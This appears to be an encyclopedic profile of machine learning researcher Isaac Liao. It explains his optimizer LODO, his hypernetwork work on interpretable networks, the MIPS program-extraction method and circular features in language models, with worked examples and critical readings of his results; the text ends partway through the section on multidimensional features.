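# Isaac Liao: His Research at MIT and Carnegie Mellon

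## From MIT to Carnegie Mellon: career and background

Isaac Liao is a machine learning researcher and a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, where Albert Gu has advised him since August 2024. He studied computer science and physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and did his first research there. His best-known work is CompressARC, a very small neural network that solves visual puzzles. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) reports that it solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles whose rules must be inferred from a few examples. CompressARC had no pretraining, the stage in which most current models train on a large body of data before being applied to a specific task. ARC Prize, which runs competitions around these puzzles, gave the work third place in its 2025 paper awards.

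Four earlier papers lead up to it. As an undergraduate, Liao designed a training method that improves itself while it runs. Around the time of his master's degree, he worked on a network that generates other, more readable networks, worked on a method for turning networks into Python code, and helped show that some language models represent the days of the week in a circle.

### Undergraduate years at MIT

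Liao went to secondary school in Ontario and twice competed for Canada in the International Physics Olympiad. In the University of British Columbia's records of the Canadian teams, *49th IPhO (2018) Lisbon, Portugal* lists him with an honourable mention, and *Report IPhO 2019* (2019) lists him with a silver medal in Israel. By his own account, he placed fifth and then second among the Canadians.

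Liao entered MIT in September 2019 and completed a double major in computer science and physics in June 2023, according to his résumé. From June 2020 until he graduated, he also worked on a machine learning project in Marin Soljačić's research group. The dates of this research come only from an older CV that Liao wrote during his master's year. Soljačić is an MIT physicist who mainly studies photonics, the control of light with structured materials, and who also helped develop wireless power transfer.

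It concerned gradient descent, the procedure used to train nearly all neural networks. A network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. In a network with a single weight w that multiplies its input, if the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, w should be 3. At w = 1, the network outputs 2 and its squared error is 16. The slope of the error at that point is −16, so a larger w would lower the error. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from w moves it to 1.8 and cuts the error to 5.76, and further steps bring w closer to 3. Real networks do this with thousands to billions of weights at once. The rule that turns slopes into steps is called the optimizer. Liao's optimizer, which he named LODO and published in 2023, adjusts its own rule during training.

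His coursework overlapped with this research. LODO uses sparse networks, in which most possible connections are missing, and in autumn 2022 he wrote a class project on how well one sparse network can imitate another. For a quantum physics course, he rederived a standard law about the eigenvalues of large random matrices. In a third project, on recommending films, he measured an improvement in accuracy of a little over 2% on the Netflix Prize data.

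Outside class he competed in Battlecode, an MIT contest in which entrants spend January writing programs that command armies of simulated robots. The organisers change the rules every year. In MIT EECS's *Robot armies duke it out in Battlecode’s epic on-screen battles*, he called the game "too complicated to play manually", with hundreds of units to direct over 2,000 turns. Liao entered alone. He won the newcomers' division in 2020, finished seventh in 2021 under the team name wololo, and won the main tournament and $8,000 in 2022. Battlecode's *Past Years* lists only four other one-person victories, by Chris Peikert in 2001, Jasper Lin in 2006 and Greg McGlynn in 2014 and 2015.

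Liao's write-up of his 2021 entry, *Battlecode 2021 Postmortem* (Liao, 2021), gives some idea of how he approaches a problem. He treats the game as a currency market in which players trade units, votes and "conviction" (the game's money), and he estimates the exchange rates. An attacking unit cost 1 conviction, while a defender had to spend about 12 to remove, on average, fewer than two attackers. He concluded that, where neither side could protect an economy, a steady stream of the cheapest attackers would drain any opponent who responded any other way.

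### Compression as a measure of knowledge

In spring 2021, Liao wrote a project report for MIT's computer vision class that bears directly on his later research. In *Differentiable Entropy Codes for Trained Image Compression*, he argued that a program can shrink a file only by partly predicting its contents, which requires some knowledge of them. The size of the smallest file a system can produce therefore measures how much it has learned. The Hutter Prize, a contest for compressing a body of human knowledge in text form, inspired the project, and Liao had no interest in making a fast or practical image format.

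The argument rests on the principle of minimum description length (MDL), by which the best explanation of some data is the one that lets us write the data down in the fewest bits. For example, the letters "ab" repeated 500 times take up a thousand characters, but the instruction "write ab 500 times" has only about twenty. If a coin toss had decided each letter, there would almost certainly be no such shortcut, and a description would have to give every toss, at one bit each. The short description of the repeating string is also its rule, and anyone who has the rule can predict the next letter. The full description has to include both the rule and any corrections it needs, so a rule that merely memorises the data gains nothing.

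Liao and Gu trace the principle to Jorma Rissanen's 1978 work and describe it as a search for the shortest self-contained program that prints the data. Nobody can complete that search, because there are far too many candidate programs. Description length also depends on the language used, since a rule that is short in one programming language may be long in another. This difference hardly matters when there is a great deal of data, but it can determine which explanation is chosen when there is very little.

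The 2021 project represents an image as a list of numbers, each known to lie within some interval, and a table of corrections. A decoder network starts from a small uniform image and repeatedly doubles its size, with the list of numbers determining what it draws. For every pixel and colour, it outputs a probability distribution over possible values. The better these predictions are, the shorter the table needed to restore the original image exactly.

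A number takes more bits to store when its interval is narrower. Liao calculates the number of bits as the negative logarithm of the fraction of the range that remains. For example, restricting a point to the first quadrant of a circle leaves one quarter of the circle, which takes two bits. To store the list, the encoder starts a random number generator from an agreed seed, generates whole lists until one fits all the intervals, and records only the number of tries. The decoder runs the same generator for the same number of tries to get the same list.

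The number of tries grows exponentially with the amount of information, which Liao measured in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. A guess at one bit is right half the time, and a guess at one nat about 37% of the time (1/e). Above roughly 10 nats the search became impractical, so he cut the list into pieces of about 8 nats, or some 3,000 tries each. This and other workarounds made the real files far larger than the theoretical size. Liao replied that the excess came from the storage method and was unrelated to what the network had learned about images. That is a fair defence for his purpose, but it means that success is measured by a calculated length and not by the size of an actual file. CompressARC's training likewise minimises the expected length of a code that nobody writes out.

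His cost formula is a special case of the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose that a sender and a receiver share a reference distribution q, and that the sender wants to convey a sample from a different distribution p. The divergence from p to q is the average, over samples x drawn from p, of the logarithm of p(x)/q(x):

KL(p ‖ q) = average over x from p of log( p(x) / q(x) )

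Liao and Gu's blog post *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, which shares its title with their paper, uses this quantity as the length of the code that specifies the sample. If p is uniform over a quarter of the range and q is uniform over all of it, the ratio of p to q is 4 throughout that quarter and the divergence is log 4, or two bits, as in the circle example.

The same formula works for bell curves. Let q be N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let p be N(1,1), the same curve moved one unit to the right. At a point x, the logarithm of p/q is x − ½. The average of x under p is 1, so the divergence is 0.5 nats, or about 0.72 bits after dividing by the natural logarithm of 2. Two identical curves have a divergence of zero. If p stays centred at 0 but shrinks to a tenth of the width of q, the divergence is about 1.81 nats, or 2.6 bits, because specifying a value more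 precisely takes information.

A variational autoencoder (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, uses the divergence as a price. An encoder network converts each item of data into a mean and a spread, which define a distribution for a random code z. A decoder network then tries to rebuild the item from a sample of z. Gradient descent trains both networks to minimise a sum:

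loss = reconstruction error + KL(distribution of z ‖ N(0,1))

A code that ignores the item incurs no penalty but gives the decoder no information about it, while a very precise code allows a faithful copy but incurs a large penalty. Training balances the two by keeping the details that reduce reconstruction error by more than they add to the penalty. The VAE is a form of variational inference, a family of methods that replace a probability distribution that is too hard to compute with a simpler one, tuned to be as close as possible.

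On his homepage Liao writes that in the image project he independently reinvented several techniques from variational inference without knowing that the field had them. Two of these are easy to recognise in the project report:

- **The reparameterization trick.** Gradient descent needs to know how the result would change if an interval moved slightly, and a number drawn directly from inside the interval carries no such information. Liao drew from a fixed range first and then stretched and shifted the draw into the interval, so that the result depends smoothly on the interval's bounds.
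- **KL annealing.** When information cost its full price from the start, the optimizer learned to encode nothing before it could discover that the codes were useful. Liao made information cheap early in training and gradually raised the price.

Liao says he had not met these ideas before. The report makes this plausible, since he describes both in his own vocabulary and gives a practical reason for each. His system also lacks the encoder network of a standard VAE, which is an important difference. Instead, it uses gradient descent to search for the codes of each new image separately. CompressARC also finds its codes by gradient descent.

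### Max Tegmark's group and interpretability

According to the older CV, Liao was a researcher at the Beneficial AI Foundation in July and August 2023, after graduating, advised by Max Tegmark. In September he began a Master of Engineering in electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, again under Tegmark, and he finished it in May 2024. Tegmark is an MIT physicist who turned to AI research and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology. The introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Max Tegmark* describes him as outspoken about long-term existential risks from AI, and his MIT research group had AI safety in its name.

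Liao's subject there was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a trained network runs from its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. For example, a network might read a string of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones is odd. Testing can show that it answers correctly on a million strings, but not how it does so. A researcher might find that one number in its hidden state, the list of numbers it holds internally while processing an input, changes sign at every 1 and stays the same at every 0. That number holds the running answer, so the researcher now has an algorithm to check, including for strings longer than any in the test. Liao gave this kind of verification as one purpose of his work at the time. Larger networks are much harder to interpret because a single fact may not be stored in a single number.

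Two of his regular co-authors, Ziming Liu and Eric Michaud, were then doctoral students with Tegmark. Liu, Liao and Tegmark wrote the 2023 paper on generating interpretable networks. The following year, Liu became widely known for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, an alternative design in which each connection has an adjustable curve instead of a single weight. Michaud had proposed a theory of why language models improve smoothly as they grow. He was first author of the 2024 paper on turning networks into Python code, which Liu co-wrote, and second author, after Josh Engels, of the one on circular features.

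During his master's year, Liao was also a teaching assistant for MIT's introductory mechanics course, which had about 700 students. He helped build a system that used a large language model, a network trained to predict text, to write physics problems and answer students' questions. *Streamlining Physics Problem Generation to Support Physics Teachers* (El-Adawy, Liao and colleagues, *The Physics Teacher*, 2024) came out of this work. It covers ways of prompting a model to reason in steps so that the problems it generates are suitable for teaching. In the rest of his research, Liao studies the networks themselves.

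### Carnegie Mellon

Liao started his PhD in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon in August 2024 and expects to finish in May 2030. His adviser, Albert Gu, is an assistant professor there and a co-founder of the AI company Cartesia. Gu works on the design of models for sequences such as text and audio. Most language models look back over all the preceding text each time they produce more, which becomes slow as the text grows. Gu's models instead compress earlier data into what he calls a "summary of everything" and update it as new data arrives, as TIME's *Albert Gu* (2024) explains. The best-known model of this kind is Mamba, which he introduced with Tri Dao of Princeton in December 2023.

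Liao does not explain in his résumé why he moved from Tegmark's group to Gu's. With the move, his research shifted from analyzing trained networks to solving puzzles by compression. He was already interested in compression as a master's student at MIT, when his homepage listed minimum description length first among his research interests, followed by variational inference and hypernetworks, which are networks that output the weights of another network.

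From May to August 2025, he was a machine learning research intern at the trading firm Jane Street. He built generative models to infer market activity that the firm could not observe directly, and worked on combining the outputs of several networks trained on market data. He also presented CompressARC that year, at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea in April and to NVIDIA's language model reasoning team in September.

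## Networks that train or generate other networks

Liao's first two research papers use one neural network to set the weights of another. LODO is an optimizer that contains a network. The paper with Liu and Tegmark uses a hypernetwork to generate weights, in the hope that people can understand them.

### Why the gradient is a poor guide

The function f(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²) describes a valley that curves 100 times more sharply along x than along y, with its minimum at (0, 0). At the point (1, 1), the gradient, or list of slopes, is (100, 1). Gradient descent multiplies both slopes by the same learning rate. Any rate above 0.02 makes x overshoot further at each step, so the rate has to be small. At a rate of 0.01, one step from (1, 1) brings x to 0 but y only to 0.99, and after 100 steps y is still about 0.37.

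Newton's method corrects for this with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how much each slope changes as each weight changes. Here the Hessian H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its inverse has 0.01 and 1. Multiplying the gradient g by the inverse gives

H⁻¹g = (0.01 × 100, 1 × 1) = (1, 1)

and subtracting this from (1, 1) leads straight to the minimum.

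A preconditioner is a matrix that rescales and rotates the gradient before the optimizer takes a step. For a bowl-shaped function, the ideal preconditioner is the inverse Hessian. But the Hessian is large, with n² entries for n weights, or about 9 billion for a network with 95,000 weights. Adam, the most common optimizer, avoids this problem by rescaling each weight's step separately. Quasi-Newton methods use a fixed formula to estimate the inverse Hessian from past gradients, but noisy gradients easily make the estimate inaccurate.

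### How LODO works

Liao, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Optimize Quasi-Newton Methods*, proposed to learn the preconditioner instead. Other researchers had already trained networks to act as optimizers, but they did so beforehand, on a collection of practice problems. This stage, called meta-training, is slow, and the resulting optimizer may fail on a problem unlike those it practised on. LODO, short for "learning to optimize during optimization", has no practice stage. It starts out as ordinary gradient descent with momentum and changes its preconditioner, G, while it trains the network at hand. Each round has four parts:

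1. Multiply m, a running average of past gradients, by G and subtract the result from the weights x.
2. Compute the loss at the new weights.
3. Work backwards through the calculation to find how the new loss depends on the weights, and then continue back through part 1 to find how it depends on θ, the adjustable numbers inside G. This second set of slopes is the hypergradient. Adam uses it to change θ in the direction that would have made the last step better.
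4. Add the new gradient to the running average.

In symbols, with ℓ for the loss, parts 1 and 3 are

x(t+1) = x(t) − G(θ(t)) m(t)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + Adam(slope of ℓ(t+1) with respect to θ(t))

In a simplified case with no momentum and every entry of G free to change, the update to a diagonal entry is proportional to the weight's old slope times its new slope. The entry grows if the two slopes have the same sign, because the step was too short, and shrinks if the sign has flipped, because the step went too far. In the valley above, the slope along y goes from 1 to 0.99, so later steps along y become longer.

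The hypergradient measures only the effect on the next loss, which is a weakness because the step that lowers the loss most now may not be the best over thousands of steps. Liao and colleagues added momentum to counter this, and their tests show that it helps.

LODO multiplies the gradient by G without writing G out in full. It pads the gradient to about twice its length and passes it through 16 layers. Each layer shuffles the entries in a fixed random order, then mixes them in groups of four, using a 4 × 4 block of adjustable numbers for each group. The gradient then passes back through mirror images of the same layers, which makes G symmetric, like the true inverse Hessian. An entry can influence four entries after one layer, up to 16 after two, and up to 262,144 after nine, which is more than the padded gradient of a 95,000-weight network contains. The number of layers needed therefore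 grows with log n, and the computation in each layer grows with n, so the total computation is O(n log n). For that network, multiplying by G takes about 24 million small multiplications, compared with 9 billion for a full matrix. G still takes a lot of memory, since at these settings it has 128 adjustable numbers for every weight in the network being trained.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect the method to work. Liao and colleagues show that a simplified G moves towards the inverse Hessian when the learning rate is small and the loss is bowl-shaped with a minimum that wanders at random. The wandering helps because it reveals the curvature in every direction. They also argue that the shuffle-and-mix design can very probably represent a wide range of matrices, though this depends on an unproved assumption about how quickly random swaps shuffle a list.

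### What the tests found

| Test | LODO | Adam | Best other affordable optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy bowl: loss after 100,000 steps | 8.99 | 15.28 | 13.96 (O-LBFGS) |
| Digit images: loss after 300,000 steps | 0.696 | 0.830 | 0.683 (Yogi) |
| Photo classification: accuracy after 3,000 steps | 84.5% | 87.3% | 88.5% (Yogi) |
| Photo classification: accuracy after 24,000 seconds | 67.4% | 86.3% | 86.9% (Yogi) |

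The noisy bowl matches the theory most closely. It has 100 weights, its steepest direction curves a thousand times more than its flattest, and its minimum shifts at every step. Newton's method, which uses the exact Hessian, achieves the best possible loss of 7.41. LODO gets much closer to that than Adam or O-LBFGS, a quasi-Newton method adapted to noisy gradients. When LODO and O-LBFGS both run for 300 seconds, the gap between them narrows, with losses of 10.05 for LODO and 10.80 for O-LBFGS. Even so, the learned G only roughly approximates the inverse Hessian. Its error is about 0.75 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and a matrix of zeros scores 1. Errors in flat directions probably account for much of this, since they count fully in the score but harm the loss less.

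Liao and colleagues then froze a G that had trained on one bowl for 100,000 steps and applied it to a new bowl. Within 10 steps the loss grew to about 5 × 10²². They conclude that LODO should learn during use and not beforehand. The valley example shows how a preconditioner fitted to one problem can diverge on another. The ideal matrix for ½(100x² + y²) takes long steps along y. On ½(x² + 100y²), where y is the steep direction, it sends y from 1 to −99 and then to 9,801.

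The digit test used a convolutional network with about 95,000 weights, which predicts handwritten digits from the MNIST collection one pixel at a time. LODO finished close behind Yogi, a variant of Adam, and none of the quasi-Newton methods converged. LODO's large margin over Adam deserves some caution, because plain momentum also beat Adam easily, with a training loss of 0.708, and the settings were tuned on runs of at most 8,000 steps, far short of the final 300,000. LODO, Yogi and momentum were nearly level on held-out images, at 0.689, 0.686 and 0.689. The comparison with cut-down versions of LODO is more informative. The training loss rose to 0.770 with a single learned rate for all weights, and training diverged with a separate learned rate for each weight. This supports the idea that one weight's slope should influence another weight's step.

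The last test trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Liao and colleagues write that LODO "performs competitively" with Adam, Yogi, momentum and LARS, another common optimizer, but their figures don't support this. After equal numbers of steps, those four reached accuracies of 87.2% to 88.5%, and LODO was 2.7 points below the lowest of them. It beat only RMSprop, which had largely failed to train. At equal time it trailed Adam by 19 points, because it completed about 760 steps to Adam's 1,900. LODO was designed for convolutional networks, where the optimizer's own work should be a small part of the total. That held for the digit network, where training was about a fifth slower, but not for ResNet-18. Liao and colleagues acknowledge the high memory use and slow steps, and describe LODO as a "stepping stone".

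### Learned optimizers since LODO

Later researchers have cited LODO, but it has not come into general use. Castera and Ochs (2024), in *From Learning to Optimize to Learning Optimization Algorithms*, mention it as a case of learning a quasi-Newton method "on the fly in the online setting". They instead train their own optimizer in advance, and examine why optimizers trained this way usually transfer so badly. They point out that hand-designed optimizers mostly behave the same way when a problem is shifted or rescaled or its variables are reordered. A learned optimizer has to acquire these properties from examples unless its designer builds them in, as Castera and Ochs do.

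Most of the recent progress has come from this other route, training in advance. The largest attempt was VeLO, which Luke Metz and colleagues introduced in 2022. According to *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), VeLO's meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip), yet VeLO still failed on models above 600 million parameters. The paper's replacement is meta-trained in 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with images of 8 × 8 pixels. It remains stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, where it outperforms AdamW, the commonly used version of Adam. Part of the gain comes from learning less, because a person still chooses the step size and the method borrows a hand-designed component from the optimizer Muon. On a 124-million-parameter model, its best version reached a loss of 3.3559, about the same as Muon's 3.3564.

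Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, address a problem related to LODO's short-sightedness. Practice runs normally start from scratch, so a learned optimizer gets much more practice on early training than on later stages. They restart many runs from saved later states and initially train the optimizer to imitate a hand-designed one. The resulting optimizer beats both AdamW and Muon at 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon remains the best at 1.3 billion.

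Developers of large models still use optimizers whose formulas were written by people. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists 28 of the highest-scoring language models, and wherever the developer disclosed the optimizer, it was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews evidence that Muon is about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW in pretraining. AdamW treats a weight matrix as a collection of unrelated numbers, while Muon computes one update for the whole matrix, so each weight's step depends on the slopes of others. LODO's digit experiments suggested that such interactions are useful, but Muon gets them from a fixed calculation that takes much less computation than LODO.

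### A hypernetwork for readable networks

LODO uses G as a tool, so people don't need to understand how G works. In *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks*, Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023) set out to produce networks that people can understand. Ordinary training produces weights that are hard to interpret. Researchers can make a network interpretable by writing a known algorithm into it by hand, but they can't discover new algorithms this way. A hypernetwork might produce interpretable networks and still find new algorithms, if it favours simple patterns of weights without being given an algorithm to use.

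The task was to compute the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a list of numbers. Each generated network has 16 inputs, 48 hidden neurons and one output. For every connection, the hypernetwork receives its position in the network and a few random numbers. It applies the same small set of operations to all connections and passes information between those that share a neuron. Regular patterns are therefore easy for it to produce. Irregular weights have to come through a separate channel that carries memorised values, and training charges for the information in that channel, measured as a KL divergence D. With L for the generated network's error, the quantity to minimise is

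log(L + βD)

Higher values of β favour simplicity over accuracy. This trade-off applies the minimum description length principle to the weights. Another network takes β as input and outputs the hypernetwork's weights, so a single training run covers a range of trade-offs. The experiment used 33 random seeds and values of β from 10⁻¹² to 1.

### Three ways to add up absolute values

Liao and colleagues drew the generated networks as diagrams in which strongly connected neurons pull each other closer, and found three algorithms. Two are easiest to describe with ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, although the networks use a smoothed version. For x = (3, −2), the right answer is 5.

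**The double-sided algorithm** gives each input two hidden neurons, one for positive values and one for negative:

ReLU(3) + ReLU(−3) + ReLU(−2) + ReLU(2) = 3 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 5

This is the method the researchers expected, and it is the most accurate of the three and the hardest to learn.

**The pudding algorithm** adds up the inputs as they are and then repairs the negative ones. The plain sum is 3 − 2 = 1. The −2 should have counted as +2, so the sum is too low by twice 2:

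2 × (ReLU(−3) + ReLU(2)) + (3 − 2) = 4 + 1 = 5

A mirror-image version doubles the positive inputs and subtracts the sum of all the inputs, giving 6 − 1 = 5. One neuron can compute this sum if the network adds a large constant to keep the neuron's input positive and subtracts the constant at the output, as in ReLU(10 + 1) − 10 = 1. For 16 inputs, the method needs 17 hidden neurons, compared with 32 for the double-sided method. The researchers had not expected so few to be enough. The method was also the most common one among the generated networks, though they almost always implement it imperfectly.

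**The convexity algorithm** only approximates the L1 norm, which is a convex function, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl. The algorithm adds up many hinge-shaped functions that point in random directions, which also makes a bowl. But if the directions are spread evenly, the total depends only on the straight-line distance from the origin, so (3, −2) and (3.6, 0) get practically the same answer although their L1 norms are 5 and 3.6. The hypernetwork can generate random weights without adding any complexity, which makes this the simplest solution.

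To sort thousands of networks without looking at each one, Liao and colleagues defined three measures, which they call order parameters after a term in physics:

- **Double-sidedness** checks whether every input has both a strong positive and a strong negative connection, relative to the median connection.
- **Strongest connection** is the largest weight in the first layer. A low value indicates the convexity algorithm.
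- **Seed dependence** compares two networks that the same hypernetwork generates from different random seeds. A value near 0 means that it has memorised the weights.

The networks fall into three rough clusters on these measures, although the researchers chose the boundaries by hand. The convexity algorithm always appears first in training. The pudding or double-sided algorithm may then replace it, and the double-sided algorithm sometimes replaces pudding. At high β the convexity algorithm often remains until the end of training, while at low β the same hypernetwork goes on to produce more accurate algorithms.

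Some hypernetworks produced the pudding algorithm with almost no memorised information at any β. Liao and colleagues suspected that these follow a general procedure, assigning hidden neurons to inputs at random each time, while the others store one particular assignment. When they removed the source of memorised values, only the hypernetworks suspected of following a general procedure still generated working networks. Without retraining, such a hypernetwork could also generate networks with more inputs or a different number of hidden neurons, many of them about as accurate as those of the original size. This is the paper's best evidence of a general method, because weights memorised for 16 inputs would be useless for 20.

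### How far one toy task goes

As a baseline, the researchers trained the same 16-input network directly with Adam. It had a lower loss than the generated networks but was much harder to interpret. They could only hypothesize that it uses something like the pudding algorithm, with several hidden neurons of mixed sign serving one input and the remaining neurons connected to everything at random strengths.

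The comparison shows that a readable solution can exist where ordinary training finds a messy one, but not that finding it requires a hypernetwork. The Adam baseline had no comparable pressure towards simplicity, and Liao and colleagues did not test methods of adding it that need less computation, such as penalising large weights or removing weak connections. The judgement of readability also rests on people who looked at diagrams and already knew the function being computed. Anyone can check a proposed algorithm for the L1 norm with pencil and paper, but in a network that does something nobody can specify, such as judging the tone of a sentence, a short description of the weights might still mean nothing to a reader. The pudding algorithm is evidence in the paper's favour, since it surprised its discoverers and they understood it anyway. But it is a single example, for a function that can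 be written in one line, and Liao and colleagues call the work "a preliminary report" and leave realistic problems to the future.

Liao gave an invited talk on the work in May 2025 at Stanford's Enigma Project, which uses AI models to study the brain. Other researchers have meanwhile used hypernetworks on a larger scale and for a different purpose. In *LoGAH*, which cites the 2023 paper, Zhou, Knyazev and colleagues (2024) use them to predict good starting weights for training models of up to 774 million parameters. Their smallest hypernetwork has 2.5 million parameters. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, their best starting weights raised one model's final accuracy from 57.0% to 63.5%, but on the much larger ImageNet the gain over random starting weights was only 0.1 points. They measured accuracy, not readability, so the idea that generated weights are easier to understand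 still depends on the L1 norm.

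## Extracting programs and finding circular features

Liao's two interpretability papers of February and May 2024 begin with networks already trained in the ordinary way, whereas the hypernetwork paper was an attempt to generate networks that people could read from the start.

### From weights to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, short for "mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis". Tegmark conceived the project, and Michaud, Liao, Vedang Lad and Liu share equal credit. MIPS produces a program from examples of a task's inputs and outputs, without anyone inspecting the network.

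The networks are recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence one item at a time and update a hidden state at each step. With x for the current item, h for the hidden state and y for the output,

h(i) = f(h(i−1), x(i))

y(i) = g(h(i))

where f and g are themselves small networks.

MIPS first looks for the smallest RNN that solves the task perfectly. Five numbers determine an RNN's size: the length of the hidden state, and the width and depth of f and of g. MIPS ranks the roughly 75 million possible designs from simplest to most complex. It trains five networks of each design it tries, moving up the ranking until a network gets every test example right, and then searches back down for the simplest design that still succeeds. The resulting size can show what the network stores. To output the item from k steps earlier, the smallest network needed k + 1 hidden numbers, one for each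 item it had to store.

Even the smallest network usually has weights that look random, because many different sets of weights compute the same thing. Suppose the task is to add the last two numbers. A tidy network would store the current number p and the previous number q, and output p + q. Another network could store u = p + q and v = p − q, and output u. After reading 5 and then 2, the tidy network holds (2, 5) and the other holds (7, −3), and both output 7. The tidy network's update rule is to move p into q and put the new item x in p. The other network's rule is

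new u = x + (u + v)/2

new v = x − (u + v)/2

The two produce the same output for every input, and training starts from random weights, so nothing makes it end at the tidy version.

MIPS uses symmetry transformations to get closer to the tidy version. It multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix A and adjusts the surrounding weights to cancel the change. If the update rule multiplies h by a matrix W, the new matrix is AWA⁻¹. Ideally this is diagonal, so that each hidden number depends only on its own previous value and the input. A memory that passes items from slot to slot, like p and q, cannot take that form, so MIPS uses the more general Jordan normal form, which also lets one hidden number feed into its neighbour. Further steps simplify how the input enters the hidden state, remove unneeded constants and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. State space models such as Gu's Mamba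 avoid the problem by making the matrix diagonal from the start.

Liao stresses this part of MIPS in his résumé, where he writes that he simplified RNNs "into standard forms using symmetry transformations". Without the simplification, the program for adding the last five numbers has starting values such as 198 and 483 and lines such as "next_a = -b+c+190". With it, the program shifts five stored numbers along by one place and adds them up.

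MIPS then converts the hidden states from decimal numbers into bits or whole numbers. For binary addition, 10,000 hidden states fall into four tight clusters, the right number for two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling the clusters 00, 01, 10 and 11 and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Three bits allow 40,320 labellings and four bits about 21 trillion, so this approach is impractical for many more bits. For whole numbers, MIPS looks for even spacing. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5. They equal 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2, so the network is in effect storing 1, 2, 4 and 5. When there are several hidden numbers, the points form a slanted grid, and MIPS finds its axes in a similar way.

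At this stage a lookup table can describe the whole network by listing the next state and output for each combination of state and input. MIPS then searches for short formulas that reproduce the table. For bits, it tries logical formulas. For whole numbers, it tries a weighted sum and, if that fails, searches by brute force through combinations of ten basic operations. Finally, it inserts the formulas into a Python template that loops over the input.

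### The recovered adder

For the addition of two binary numbers, MIPS generated a program with these two lines at its core:

next_a = b ^ c ^ d

next_b = b+c+d>1

Here c and d are the current digits of the two numbers, and the symbol ^ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The variable a is the output digit and b is the carry. With the lowest digit first, 3 is written 1, 1, 0 and 1 is written 1, 0, 0. The program adds them as follows:

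| Step | Carry in (b) | Digit of 3 (c) | Digit of 1 (d) | Output (a) | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 0, 0, 1, or 4. Engineers call this method the ripple-carry adder, and it is also how people add on paper. Nobody had given MIPS the rule. Working by hand, Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, not only those in the test set.

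### Where MIPS works and where it fails

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, each of which turns one or two lists of numbers into a new list. In the journal version, which appeared in December 2024, Michaud and colleagues also list which kind of formula each task calls for. Sorting the results this way shows where the successes come from:

| Formula the task calls for | Tasks | Solved | Example of a solved task |
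|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of whole numbers | 18 | 17 | Sum of the last five numbers |
| Logical formula for bits | 15 | 10 | Binary addition |
| Other formula for whole numbers | 27 | 5 | Absolute value |
| Beyond what MIPS can express | 2 | 0 | None |

More than half of the successes are weighted sums, the easiest kind of program to extract. The researchers also removed every task that their RNNs could not learn perfectly, so the score measures only how often MIPS extracts an algorithm that a network has already learned.

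Michaud and colleagues describe two main ways MIPS fails. Sometimes the hidden states lie close to a grid, but noise or curvature puts a few in the wrong place. The lookup table then has a few wrong entries, and no simple formula fits it exactly. This happened when the task was to subtract the previous number's absolute value from the current one's. A person could guess the rule from the table and ignore the errors, but MIPS requires an exact match. In other cases, such as finding the most common number so far, the RNNs stored information in continuously varying quantities instead of separate states, and MIPS cannot turn such quantities into program variables.

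GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30 of the tasks but missed 13 that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues write that their benchmark "can never show" that MIPS outperforms a language model, because language models can write many complicated programs that MIPS cannot. They only wanted to know whether MIPS could solve some tasks that a language model could not. The comparison was uneven even for that purpose, because GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts at each task but saw only a pair of ten-item lists, while each RNN trained for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples.

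The GPT-4 result is outdated, since current models are far better programmers. Unlike a language model solving the same task from examples, however, MIPS provides evidence of how a particular network works, because it extracts its program from that network.

### Features with more than one dimension

MIPS can read a hidden state because the networks are tiny and their tasks are exact. A language model's hidden state has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and researchers must first find out which variables it holds. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. The first version marks Engels and Liao as equal contributors, but the final version lists Liao third. Liao's résumé lists the discovery of circular features for the days of the week as part of his own research.

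The paper challenges one form of the linear representation hypothesis. In that form, a network represents each feature, or property of the input, as a single direction in its hidden state, and the distance along that direction gives the feature's strength. An early sign of such directions came from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen".

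Some features may need several dimensions, but using two numbers does not in itself make a feature two-dimensional. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it in either of two ways:

- **Into independent parts.** Latitude and longitude can describe a place together, but if knowing one reveals nothing about the other, they are two features.
- **Into parts that are never active together.** A text's language might take up several dimensions, but if each word activates only the direction for French or the one for German, these are separate features.

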